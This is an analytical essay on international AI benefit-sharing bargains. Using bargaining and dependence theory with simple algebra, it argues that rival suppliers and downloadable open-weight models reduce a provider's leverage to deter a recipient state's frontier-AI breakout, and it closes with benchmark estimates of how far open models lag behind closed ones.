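# How rival suppliers and open-weight models weaken the threat to withdraw AI benefits

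## What is the bargain, and why does a substitute weaken it?

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) rest on an exchange between states. One state, the recipient, agrees not to develop frontier AI, meaning models among the most capable at the time. In return, another state, the provider, shares some of the benefits of such models, directly or through firms under its jurisdiction. The recipient gets better medicine, better software and faster economic growth without paying to build the systems, and the provider faces fewer states racing to build dangerous AI. If the recipient later starts developing frontier AI itself (breakout), the provider withdraws the benefits (revocation).

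The threat of revocation deters breakout only to the extent that revocation would hurt the recipient. A state with no replacement for a service loses its whole value, while a state that can turn to another supplier, or run a model it has already downloaded, loses only the difference in value, plus the expense and trouble of switching. A recipient's fallback, which economists call an outside option, is the best it can obtain from other sources after the provider cuts it off. The provider's leverage is the loss that remains once the recipient has turned to its fallback.

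### The exchange in existing proposals

The precedent is "Atoms for Peace", the initiative President Eisenhower presented to the United Nations General Assembly in December 1953. Countries would accept oversight and limits on weapons development in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, applied the idea to AI, with the United States and its democratic allies in the lead, and in an interview with Lawfare named its three pillars as safety regulation, benefit sharing and non-proliferation. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has described a related strategy, quoted in the critical essay *The Hopium Wars*, in which a coalition of democracies holds military superiority as "the stick" and offers countries that support it a share in the benefits of powerful AI as "the carrot". Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions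 for Advanced AI*, were more tentative and only speculated that access to frontier AI could give states a reason to join a governance regime.

Other proposals rely mainly on exclusion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would restrict non-participating states' access to the most advanced AI chips. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes further. It would reserve for its parties the AI activities that are acceptable only under international supervision, and deny non-parties the chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence.

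These rules mostly cover who gets in. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found two expectations in the literature about what happens when a member violates an agreement. In one, the violation leads to sanctions or goes to the UN Security Council, as under most other treaties. In the other, the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Revoking AI benefits is a sanction, and part of its appeal is that a provider can do it alone, without a Security Council vote or force.

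### What a provider can offer

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) give the fullest catalogue of benefits in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They sort them by stage of production: the resources that go into AI systems, access to the finished systems, and the profits.

Resources include data, skilled people, knowledge of training methods and, above all, compute (the chips and data centres that developers need to train and run models). A group of states could set up a common pool of compute and grant time on it to users who meet agreed criteria, much as European states pooled money for particle physics at CERN.

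Access means using models that someone else has built. A company could charge less for it in poorer countries, as some streaming and software firms already do. In January 2025 a paid ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month, which Dennis and colleagues put at a fifth or more of average income per person in low-income countries. A government can also lend foreign buyers the money. The Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million of such financing for American AI technologies between January 2020 and September 2023, a small fraction of what a serious bargain would need.

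Sharing profits means giving out cash or shares in AI companies. Under the "Windfall Clause", a 2019 proposal, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. A trust or an international body could distribute the money.

Dennis and colleagues did not design their catalogue around revocation, but some of the options suit it much better than others. A provider can scale cloud computing up or down, or end it, but it cannot easily take back chips that are already in the recipient's data centres, and it cannot take back training that engineers have received or a method they have learned. A provider can also stop future cash payments, but the recipient loses nothing if another donor is willing to replace them. Resources also carry a danger that a subscription discount does not, since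 the recipient would need the same compute and know-how for breakout. Dennis and colleagues cite modelling work on AI races in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and laggard, and so tempts the laggard into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

For these reasons, access to finished models seems the natural thing to offer in the bargain. The leverage this gives depends on how the recipient gets access.

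### Access through a server and possession of a model

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights". A company that sells access to a model usually keeps this file on its own servers. The user's software sends a request over the internet through an application programming interface (API), and the servers run the model and send back the answer. Because the user never holds the model, the company can filter requests, limit their number, or refuse them by account or country.

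AI companies have refused to serve whole countries for years. According to Dennis and colleagues, in January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela, and Anthropic did not offer Claude in those countries or in Libya and Myanmar. A government can also order companies to withhold access, and in June 2026 the United States cut off foreign access.

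The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file, so anyone can copy it, and anyone with enough hardware can run it without sending the developer a request. If the developer later takes the file down, the copies still work. Dennis and colleagues, writing about safety, warn that under some modes of access it becomes "practically impossible" to restrict the use of capabilities or recall them once they have spread widely. A provider whose contribution to the bargain is a published model therefore has nothing left to withdraw, except perhaps later versions and technical help.

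In practice, the two arrangements overlap. Many users of open-weight models don't download them but rent access from a cloud company that runs them on its own servers. Dennis and colleagues note that the availability of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, depended on the platform offering it, and their examples of such platforms include Amazon's and Google's clouds. A ministry that uses an open-weight model through an American cloud is in much the same position as one that uses ChatGPT, because the American company can close the account. The ministry with the open-weight model can recover by moving it to other machines, if it has them.

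### Power as the difficulty of replacement

The idea that your power over a partner depends on how hard it would be for them to replace you is much older than AI. The economist Albert Hirschman developed it for trade in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), with Nazi Germany's dealings with its smaller neighbours in mind. He argued that trade adds to a state's power in two ways. It brings in goods that are useful in war (the "supply effect"), and it gives the state something that its partners are afraid to lose (the "influence effect"). A powerful state can take away what a neighbour gains from trading with it. But the threat is weak if the neighbour can trade with somebody else instead, so a state that wants influence should prefer partners that would find it hard to switch, and should try to keep switching hard.

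The book drew little notice when it came out. The economist Barry Eichengreen recounts that it received one brief summary in the *American Political Science Review* and then almost no citations before the recent revival of interest in trade as a weapon. Harvard's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes how the economists David Yang and Ernest Liu tested the book's predictions on modern trade data. They built a measure of how much pressure a country can exert by threatening to disrupt trade, and found that China has outsized influence over its partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest.

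A more general statement came from sociology. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling a person or a group "powerful" as if power were a personal trait. For Emerson it belongs to a relation, and it comes from the other side's dependence. The dependence of actor A on actor B rises with A's investment in goals that B can help or hinder, and falls with the availability of those goals outside the relation. Emerson then sets power equal to dependence:

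Pab = Dba

In Emerson's equation, the power of A over B (Pab) equals the dependence of B on A (Dba). Here A is the provider and B is the recipient. A new source of AI lowers Dba, and therefore Pab, even if the provider and its models haven't changed. Emerson adds that any estimate of dependence must account for how expensive or awkward the alternatives are to adopt, so a substitute that is harder to adopt lowers dependence less. The equation is less exact than it looks, because Emerson claimed to know only the direction of each influence and left the precise function to be found by experiment.

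Emerson gives the example of two children who are each other's only playmates, take turns and get along as equals. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with one of them. The child with two friends now depends less on the old one and, Emerson predicts, will slowly come to dominate that friendship, even if none of the three understands why. The newcomer causes this without taking sides, just by being somebody else to play with. In the same way, a second AI supplier can help a recipient escape its obligations without intending to.

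Emerson also expected unequal relations to be unstable, because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage, and doing so pushes the weaker party to restore the balance, for instance by wanting the good less or developing other sources of it. A provider that keeps reminding recipients of what it could withdraw therefore gives them a reason to prepare a fallback. Emerson's evidence was thin and came from two experiments on small groups, not from states. Among other results, people conformed less to a group the more readily other groups accepted them.

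Neither Hirschman's influence effect nor Emerson's equation accounts for time. *Power and Interdependence* (Keohane and Nye 2012, first published in 1977) does so by dividing dependence into "sensitivity" and "vulnerability." Sensitivity is the harm a country suffers from an outside change before it alters its policies, and vulnerability is the harm it continues to suffer afterward. In the book's standard example, two countries that each import 35 percent of their petroleum look equally exposed to a price rise, but if only one can shift to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable. By the same reasoning, the fact that the United States imported about 85 percent of its bauxite did not show how vulnerable it was, because that depended on how much time and money substitutes would require.

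The distinction applies fairly well to AI. If a recipient runs most of its public services on the provider's models but also has its own data centres, trained engineers and a tested copy of an open-weight model, revocation would disrupt it for some weeks or months, and after that the loss might be small. A recipient that uses the models for only a few tasks, but has no suitable hardware and no other supplier, would have less trouble in the first month and more in the third year. Statistics on how much AI each country buys from the provider would wrongly suggest that the provider has more leverage over the first. Leverage here means the loss that remains after the recipient has turned to its fallback, including the one-off cost of moving (the switching cost). This is close to what Keohane and Nye mean by vulnerability.

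They conclude that an attempt to exploit sensitivity "without regard for underlying patterns of vulnerability is likely to fail". This may be slightly too strong here. They allow that sensitivity is a source of power in the short run, and a government facing an election or a banking crisis might give in to a few months of disruption that it could in principle withstand. But breakout takes years, and a state considering it can move to its fallback beforehand.

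The provider's own alternatives also matter, because a threat is easier to believe when the provider would lose little by carrying it out. In one of their historical cases, the grain trade of 1972 to 1975, both the United States and the Soviet Union stood to lose from a break, but the United States could store its grain or give it away as food aid, while the Soviet Union would have had to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. Another case is the American embargo on Japan in 1940 and 1941. Japan was vulnerable, but it responded by attacking Pearl Harbor and the Philippines. Great leverage does not guarantee that the target will comply, and whether a given loss is enough to keep a state in the bargain also depends on what it hopes to gain from breakout.

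### A rival supplier and a published model

The two main fallbacks for a recipient, a rival supplier and an open-weight model, behave very differently.

A rival supplier, such as a company in another great power, can refuse the business or attach its own conditions, which may be no lighter than the provider's. Dennis and colleagues mention two that an AI supplier might impose: a ban on developing competing models and a requirement to use only the supplier's cloud. The recipient may thus exchange one dependence for another, and the new supplier can also withdraw access. The original provider can also negotiate with the rival directly. If both powers would rather not see more states with frontier AI, they could agree that neither will serve a state the other has cut off. This would restore both powers' leverage for as long as the agreement held. The rival's great attraction for the recipient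 is that it can keep supplying better models as the technology advances.

After a provider withdraws its AI benefits, the recipient can use an open-weight model without anyone's permission, and the provider has no supplier it can persuade to cut off copies already released. The recipient can download the model years ahead, test it quietly and keep it in reserve. Every other recipient can do the same, so publishing one model reduces the provider's leverage over all of them at once, whereas a rival supplier has to take on clients one at a time. However, the model's capabilities do not improve unless someone trains it further or publishes a successor, so it falls further behind as the frontier advances. The recipient also needs compute to run it.

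A published model also weakens the bargain before anyone breaks it. Dennis and colleagues' first listed objection to benefit sharing is that it may be redundant. They observed in early 2025 that most of the world could already use freely downloadable models near the frontier. To the extent that this is true, a recipient that keeps its promise gains little it would not have had anyway. The provider then has a smaller reward to offer and a smaller penalty to threaten, since the penalty is the loss of that reward.

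A recipient that already holds a usable open-weight model can turn down a rival supplier's harsher terms, because by Emerson's reasoning it depends less on the rival too. This advantage shrinks if the recipient could run the model only on the rival's machines.

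## How does an alternative supplier change the decision to comply?

A recipient considering breakout has to weigh what it would gain from frontier AI against what it would lose through revocation. Comparing the two with simple algebra gives the value of the fallback at which the threat of revocation stops working. The numbers in the examples are invented because nobody has measured these quantities for a real state.

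### The compliance condition

Let b be the value to the recipient of the provider's benefits in each period, say a year. Governments usually care more about benefits this year than about the same benefits later, and economists express this with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A benefit next year counts for δ times as much as the same benefit now, and a benefit in two years counts for δ² times as much. Receiving b every year forever is therefore worth b + δb + δ²b + ... = b/(1 − δ). If b = 10 and δ = 0.9, the total is 100.

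Breakout brings a gain worth G today. G covers military advantage, profits, prestige and anything else the recipient expects from developing frontier AI, minus the cost of the work. (The everyday services that its own models might one day supply belong in the fallback, or they would count twice.) The provider revokes the benefits immediately. The recipient pays the switching cost K once and then gets f per period from its fallback, so breakout is worth G − K + f/(1 − δ) in total. Compliance is worth b/(1 − δ). The recipient complies if compliance is worth at least as much, which after rearranging means:

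(b − f)/(1 − δ) + K ≥ G

The left side is the provider's leverage, and the right side is the temptation. Solving for f gives the critical fallback f*, the best fallback the recipient can have and still find compliance worthwhile:

f* = b − (1 − δ)(G − K)

The recipient can always break out next year instead. Waiting a year gives it b − f more than the fallback would, but delays the net gain G − K, which reduces that gain's present value by (1 − δ)(G − K). The recipient keeps waiting as long as b − f is at least as large as this reduction.

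Suppose b = 10, δ = 0.9 and G = 40, with no switching cost. A recipient with no fallback would lose 100 through revocation, compared with a gain of 40 from not complying. Each unit of f reduces that loss by 10. The loss is 60 at f = 4 and equals the gain at f = 6, so deterrence fails when f is above 6. A switching cost of 10 raises this threshold to 7. The threat therefore stops working before the fallback comes very close to matching the provider's AI. Estimating how many months of capability lag correspond to a value of 6 out of 10 is a separate and harder problem.

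The threshold depends heavily on the leader's patience. With no switching cost, deterrence holds up to f = 8 when δ = 0.95, but only up to f = 2 when δ = 0.8. A leader who expects to lose office next year may discount the future far more steeply than δ = 0.8 implies. Switching costs matter more to such a leader because they come immediately. A switching cost of 10 raises the threshold by 2 at δ = 0.8, compared with 1 at δ = 0.9.

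Any improvement in the fallback can make compliance less likely from the provider's point of view, because the provider doesn't know G, which depends on a foreign government's private hopes and fears. If it did know G, improvements would be harmless until f reached f*. Suppose the provider knows only that G lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Compliance is then certain if the recipient has no fallback, but the probability drops to 60 percent at f = 4 and 20 percent at f = 8. Similarly, if the provider has many recipients, each improvement in the fallback frees the most tempted of those the threat still deters.

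### When the replacement takes time

The condition so far assumes that the fallback works from the first day. But a recipient may have to find a supplier, sign contracts or build a data centre, and cannot be sure how long this will take.

Suppose that it gets nothing at first, and that in each period there is a chance a that a full replacement arrives, ready for use in the next period. After t periods the probability that it is still waiting is (1 − a) multiplied by itself t times. Adding up the lost benefits, each weighted by this probability and by the discount factor, gives the expected loss:

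b/(1 − δ(1 − a))

With b = 10 and δ = 0.9, even a modest chance of replacement makes a large difference. The table's last column gives the smallest b that would deter a recipient with G = 40, if the replacement always matches what the provider was supplying.

| Chance of replacement per period (a) | Average wait in periods | Loss from revocation | Benefit per period needed to deter G = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
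| 0 | never arrives | 100 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 53 | 7.6 |
| 1/6 | 6 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 31 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18 | 22 |

When G = 40, deterrence fails once a, the chance of finding a replacement in each period, exceeds 1/6, which makes the average wait shorter than six periods. Most of the leverage is lost at low values of a, since raising the chance from zero to one in ten nearly halves the loss from withdrawal.

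A threat that would fail against a good fallback can also still deter if the recipient has to wait for that fallback. If a fallback worth 8 is available at once, the recipient loses only 20, which is too little to deter it. If the fallback instead has a one in four chance of arriving each period, the loss rises to about 45, which is enough. But the recipient can avoid much of the wait by preparing its fallback before breakout. The fallback could also be the recipient's own frontier model, in which case the chance of arrival, a, depends on how quickly its engineers succeed.

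Labour economists have long used the same reasoning. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, used it to explain why wages do not fall until everyone has a job. In their model, an employer cannot watch workers all the time and can punish shirking only by dismissal. If dismissed workers could immediately find another job at the same wage, they would lose nothing, so everybody would shirk. Each firm therefore tries to pay more than the going wage, so that its workers have something to lose. When all firms do this, none pays more than the others, but the higher wages reduce the number of jobs, so dismissed workers face unemployment and again have something to lose.

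Shapiro and Stiglitz derive the lowest wage w at which a worker will not shirk. With the letters changed slightly to avoid a clash with b, it is:

w ≥ z + e + (a + s + r)e/q

Here z is the unemployment benefit, e is the effort that a worker would save by shirking, q is the rate at which the employer catches shirkers, a is the rate at which unemployed workers find jobs, s is the rate at which jobs end for unrelated reasons, and r is the worker's discount rate. The unemployment benefit corresponds to f in the AI example, and a means nearly the same in both. The required wage rises linearly with a, as does the required benefit in the last column of the table, which equals 4 + 36a. If a tenth of jobs end each year for unrelated reasons and workers discount at 5 percent, a fall in unemployment from 10 to 5 percent nearly doubles the premium that employers must pay above z + e. As unemployment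 approaches zero, the required wage rises without limit.

K corresponds to the other costs of dismissal that Shapiro and Stiglitz discuss. If workers who lose their jobs also have to search, move house, and give up skills that only the old employer valued, these costs can be enough to keep them working hard even under full employment. Shapiro and Stiglitz predict higher unemployment among workers who can change jobs easily, because more unemployment is needed to deter them from shirking.

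The comparison is weaker on reputation. Workers in the model are identical, so a new employer thinks no worse of someone who lost a job for shirking. But a supplier that also wants restraint from its clients would be wary of a state that has just abandoned a similar promise, and this would lower a or worsen the terms. A supplier that wants to embarrass the original provider might welcome that state.

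### Joining the bargain and keeping to it

A fallback affects the decision to enter a bargain differently from the decision to keep to it afterwards. In a textbook chapter on outside options, Muthoo describes a university bargaining over pay with an economist who holds a fixed job offer from a similar university. She will not accept less than the rival offer, but it is much less obvious that the offer raises her pay if the first university would have paid her more than that anyway.

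In the standard bargaining model, an alternative supplier changes the outcome only if it is worth more to a party than the share that party would get without it. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) set out this result, known as the outside option principle, in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* and credit it to Binmore, Shaked and Sutton. Two equally patient parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum of 1, and each round of delay makes agreement less valuable. If d is the discount factor for one round, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + d) and the other party gets d/(1 + d), so both get close to half when the rounds follow quickly. Now suppose either party can refuse an offer and leave for an outside option. An option worth less than the party's share changes nothing, because the threat to leave for something worse is not believable. If the second party's option is worth more than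 its share, it gets exactly the value of the option.

An older method treats the outside options as what the parties receive if talks fail, and splits the additional gain from agreement equally. Any improvement in a party's option therefore raises its share. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested this prediction against the strategic one, in which the options matter only if a bargainer would otherwise leave. The strategic prediction performed well by comparison.

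Suppose a bargain produces benefits worth 20 per period for two states to divide, and frontier AI is still out of the recipient's reach when it negotiates, so its fallback is worth only f. Two patient negotiators settle on 10 each whether f is 3 or 9, and the provider must offer more only when f exceeds 10. (The older method would give the recipient 11.5 at f = 3 and 14.5 at f = 9.) But when breakout later becomes possible and brings a gain of G = 40, the state with f = 3 stays in the bargain because it would lose 70 through revocation, while the state with f = 9 leaves because it would lose only 10. A provider could not have told the two states apart by looking only at how hard they bargained.

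If the recipient could already break out when it negotiates, refusing is worth more than f because it also keeps the freedom to develop frontier AI, which is worth another 4 per period at δ = 0.9. A fallback above 6 would then raise what the provider must offer to get the recipient to join. Since 6 is also the compliance threshold, the provider would at least get a warning. The danger is hidden if the fallback improves after the two sides have fixed the terms, or if the temptation appears later.

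The outside option principle is also sensitive to its assumptions. Binmore and colleagues stress that small changes in the rules can alter the result. If a party can leave after the other side refuses its offer, as well as after refusing an offer itself, the other side may or may not believe a threat that "this is my last offer", and more than one outcome is possible. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, by Abreu and Manea, studies a seller facing two buyers, which resembles a state that can sell its restraint to either of two great powers. If the buyers value the good at h and at a smaller amount l, the principle predicts that the seller trades with the first buyer at a price of h/2 or l, whichever is larger. That prediction needs extra assumptions about how the parties respond to failed negotiations. Without them, very patient parties can settle on any price between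 h/2 and h, and wasteful delay is also possible. If h = 20, the price could be anywhere from 10 to 20, so a weaker rival might still help a recipient get a better deal.

### A relationship that depends on the threat of its loss

The closest parallel to the compliance condition is in research on pay inside firms. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) examines promises that no court can enforce. A supervisor can see that an employee is cooperative and inventive but cannot prove it to a judge, so a bonus for these qualities depends on the firm's word. The firm could avoid paying by denying that the work was good. It keeps its promise because the employee would otherwise never believe such a promise again.

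The firm has a fallback too. It can pay by an objective measure, such as the number of units sold, which a court can enforce but which rewards some of the wrong behaviour. The firm therefore pays the promised bonus only if:

(profit per period with trust − profit per period without it)/r ≥ bonus

where r is the firm's discount rate. This is the compliance condition again, with the bonus it could keep in the place of G. The division is by r because the loss starts in the following period. If the objective measure becomes good enough, the firm loses little by breaking its word, the employee knows this, and no promised bonus is credible. Baker and colleagues show that this can happen even to informal agreements that would otherwise produce the best possible result.

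The fallback need not be nearly perfect to rule out trust. In the 1993 working-paper version, Baker and colleagues give an example with a discount rate of 8 percent, where their formulas imply that trust becomes impossible once the objective measure alone can deliver more than 52 percent of the greatest possible surplus (before the firm covers what the employee could earn elsewhere). Trust can also break down suddenly. In another example, without an objective measure, the firm can promise the ideal bonus at a discount rate of 5 percent, 89 percent of it at 7 percent, and nothing at 10 percent.

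An AI bargain that both sides want can fail in the same way if membership itself makes breakout more attractive. Suppose a state outside the bargain would gain only 10 from developing frontier AI, but a member with access to the provider's chips and engineers would gain 40. The state's fallback is worth 7. Outside the bargain it gets the equivalent of 8 per period, so it would gladly join for 10 and keep its promise. Once it had joined, however, it would do better to break out, because its fallback of 7 is above the threshold of 6. A provider that foresees this will not make the offer. If the fallback were worth 5, the two states could make the bargain.

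Baker and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which the objective measure is too poor for the firm to operate on it alone. Improving the measure a little then makes promises more credible, because it raises the value of the continuing relationship without improving the firm's fallback. Similarly, AI progress does not in itself weaken the provider. Cheaper chips or better software may raise both b and f, and the provider loses leverage only if f rises by more. Benefits that require the provider's cooperation, such as a jointly run research programme, raise only b.

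### A rival that sets its own terms

So far f has been a fixed number. That assumption fits a published model better than a rival supplier, because the rival's terms depend on how badly the recipient needs it.

Research on foreign aid has studied this kind of exchange. In *A Political Economy of Aid* (2009), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith model leaders who trade policy concessions for aid. The leaders on both sides gain, while the recipient's citizens lose. A leader's willingness to make the trade depends on how easily he or she can compensate supporters for the concession, which in turn depends on the government's revenue and the number of supporters the leader needs. *Competition and Collaboration in Aid-for-Policy Deals* (2016), by the same two researchers, examines rivalry and cooperation in such exchanges.

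If leaders make the decision, b and f should measure what the benefits are worth to the leaders. Suppose a rival's AI is worth only 3 to the population, because it does little for schools and clinics, but 8 to a small ruling group, because it serves the security services and a few large companies. If b = 10 for everyone, the population would strongly oppose breakout and the ruling group would favor it. A rival that wants to break up the bargain can spend its money on what the ruling group values, which may be much cheaper than replacing everything the provider supplied.

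The rival's terms can be worked out with the outside option principle. Suppose the rival's AI is worth 9 per period to the recipient before any payment or concession, and costs the rival almost nothing to supply. A recipient with no other fallback would bargain for about half, so f = 4.5. Deterrence of G = 40 then holds comfortably, even though the rival's technology looks good enough to defeat it. If a second rival offered an equally good service, competition would push f up towards 9, and deterrence would fail. Deterrence would also fail if the single rival valued winning the recipient over at 6 per period for its own strategic reasons, because the two would then have 15 to divide and the recipient would get 7.5.

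A recipient that negotiates before breakout has more leverage because it still has the provider's benefits and can demand at least 6 from the rival before it will move. Once it has moved, those benefits are gone and the rival can reopen the terms. A cautious recipient would therefore discount the rival's promise somewhat, unless it also had an open-weight model to turn to.

A rival's willingness to step in depends on what the two powers want. *Competition and Buck-passing in the Political Economy of Aid* distinguishes two motives for giving. When donors want development for its own sake, each benefits from the others' spending and is tempted to let them do it. When they give aid in exchange for policy, they compete, and one donor's aid attracts another's. By the same reasoning, two powers that only want fewer states to have frontier AI have little reason to supply a state that the other has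 cut off for breaking the bargain, and each may even be happy to let the other fund the bargain. If they are using AI to buy votes, bases or loyalty, a state that has lost one patron is an opportunity for the other. Evidence from actual aid relationships is a better guide than theory to which motive prevails.

### Uncertain detection and uncertain punishment

The compliance condition assumes that the provider notices breakout at once and revokes the benefits for good. Neither is likely to be quite true.

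If breakout stays hidden for a while, the recipient keeps the provider's benefits for longer and the loss begins later. With f = 4 and no switching cost, the loss from immediate revocation is 60. If breakout is concealed for four periods, the loss is 39 in today's terms, just too little to deter breakout when G = 40. Detection may also fail altogether. If p is the probability that breakout ever leads to revocation, again with no switching cost, the critical fallback becomes b − (1 − δ)G/p. It is 6 when revocation is certain, 5 when p = 0.8 and 2 when p = 0.5. Below p = 0.4, the threat fails to deter even a recipient with no fallback. Shapiro and Stiglitz's wage formula shows the same effect, since the employer has to pay more when shirkers are less likely to be caught.

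The probability p also has to account for the provider's willingness to act. The provider loses sales and influence by revoking access, and once breakout has happened, revocation may seem pointless, especially if the recipient offers to talk. Baker and colleagues mention a version of this problem in a footnote on renegotiation. After one side defects, the parties face the same opportunities as before, so they have good reason to start cooperating again, but if both expect this, the punishment no longer deters defection. If the recipient expects the provider to relent after some time, revocation has to last five periods to deter G = 40 when the recipient has no fallback, and eleven when it has a fallback worth 4. Few governments can credibly promise to keep up a policy that damages their own interests for that long.

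Recipients may have doubts about the other half of the promise as well. A provider might withdraw the benefits from a state that has kept its word, because of a trade dispute, say, or a change of government. Shapiro and Stiglitz observe that workers who expect to lose their jobs anyway have less reason to behave. If the recipient can break out now or never, and there is a 10 percent chance each period that the provider will cut it off regardless, the loss from revocation at f = 4 drops from 60 to about 32, and deterrence fails. (If it could still break out after being cut off, the threshold would stay at 6, because waiting would not cost it the opportunity.)

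A rival supplier makes the provider's threat less believable as well as less painful. A provider with no competitor can revoke access and hope the recipient comes back, but a provider with one may permanently lose a customer and an ally to it, and the provider's own companies will point this out. The recipient therefore has a more valuable fallback (a higher f) and good reason to expect a lower chance of revocation (a lower p). In the example, a recipient with no fallback complies if it thinks the chance of revocation is at least 40 percent, while one with a fallback worth 4 complies only if it thinks the chance is at least two in three.

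## Can a downloaded open-weight model replace access to a frontier model?

An open-weight model is the easiest fallback to measure because anyone can download one and test it against closed models, which companies offer only through their own servers. In late 2026, the best open models can do roughly what the best closed models could do two to ten months earlier, depending on what researchers test and when. A recipient relying on an open model would also need chips, engineers and, after a year or two, a newer model.

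### How far behind the best open models are

To estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones, researchers usually score an open model on standard tests (benchmarks), find the first closed model that did as well, and count the time between the two releases.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, using an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes to compare models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, trailed by 95 days at its release in July, and DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that alarmed investors in January 2025, trailed by 130 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

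The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities score and averages the gap between open models and the frontier over several months, instead of measuring it on release day. Between January and May 2026, the best open models trailed by four months, or 8 points, slightly more than the three months and 7 points Epoch AI had found in October 2025. Eight points is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart, so a four-month lag can understate the difference in ability if the frontier has just jumped. The scores are also imprecise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 152, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159, which is wider than the 8-point gap.

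The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates a model's ability from which tasks it solves and how hard they are. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, as level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In the spring, CAISI had estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the frontier.

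Several measurements cover only cyber capabilities, meaning skill at breaking into computer systems. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months for the two models that CAISI had tested, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* shows that the lag depended on the test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 separate problems and nearly seven on a simulated company network, where it had to plan and carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

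The longest estimate comes from a comparison of 17 benchmarks that predates Kimi K3. It measured the time between a closed model first passing a threshold, usually set every five percentage points, and an open model passing the same one. The recent gaps were four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot download.

### Why the estimates disagree

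Developers can train a model on exercises that closely resemble a public test, or on the test questions themselves if they fail to filter them out. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of test can matter. The model scored above 95 percent on three public sets of school competition mathematics, about as well as the leading American models. On a private test CAISI wrote, which requires rewriting a program in another programming language, it scored 42 percent, compared with 61 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 78 for GPT-5.5. Z.ai had described its model's coding ability as between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on this test.

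Tuning to the test is probably only part of the explanation. A test on which every model scores above 95 percent can hardly show a gap, even if nobody has cheated. Private tests are biased toward exaggerating the gap. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies' mistakes can lower the scores. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests. The true lag on unfamiliar work may therefore be a little under eight to ten months, though I expect it is closer to that than to Raschka's 64 days.

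The lag also depends on when it is measured. It is shortest just after a strong open model comes out, then grows by a day each day until a better open model is released. Raschka's 64-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days by 3 December.

All these estimates compare open models with closed models on public sale, but laboratories often have better models in-house. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. For Anthropic's Fable, they put the delay at only 114 days, even if Anthropic's restricted Mythos model had finished training by mid-February. Open models may therefore trail laboratories' private models by several months more than they trail the public ones. This makes little difference to a provider's leverage unless the bargain includes early access to unreleased models, because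 a recipient cannot lose access to a model it was never offered.

Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that in each era, open models caught up with that era's first closed leader in about half the time it took in the era before. In the current era, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six months. But the closed companies had released better models by then, so this measure can improve while the distance to the current leader stays the same. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the gap had been widening since January 2025.

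### What the best open models can do

According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 made a strong impression in July 2026 by beating Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of coding the front end, the part of a program that users see. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same model with further training. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. That score is an average, and results differ widely between kinds of work. The scores below, also from Artificial Analysis, appear in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

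| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks (GDPval-AA, rating) | 1,534 | 1,846 | 1,866 |
| Workflows in business software (AutomationBench-AA) | 58% | 73% | 70% |
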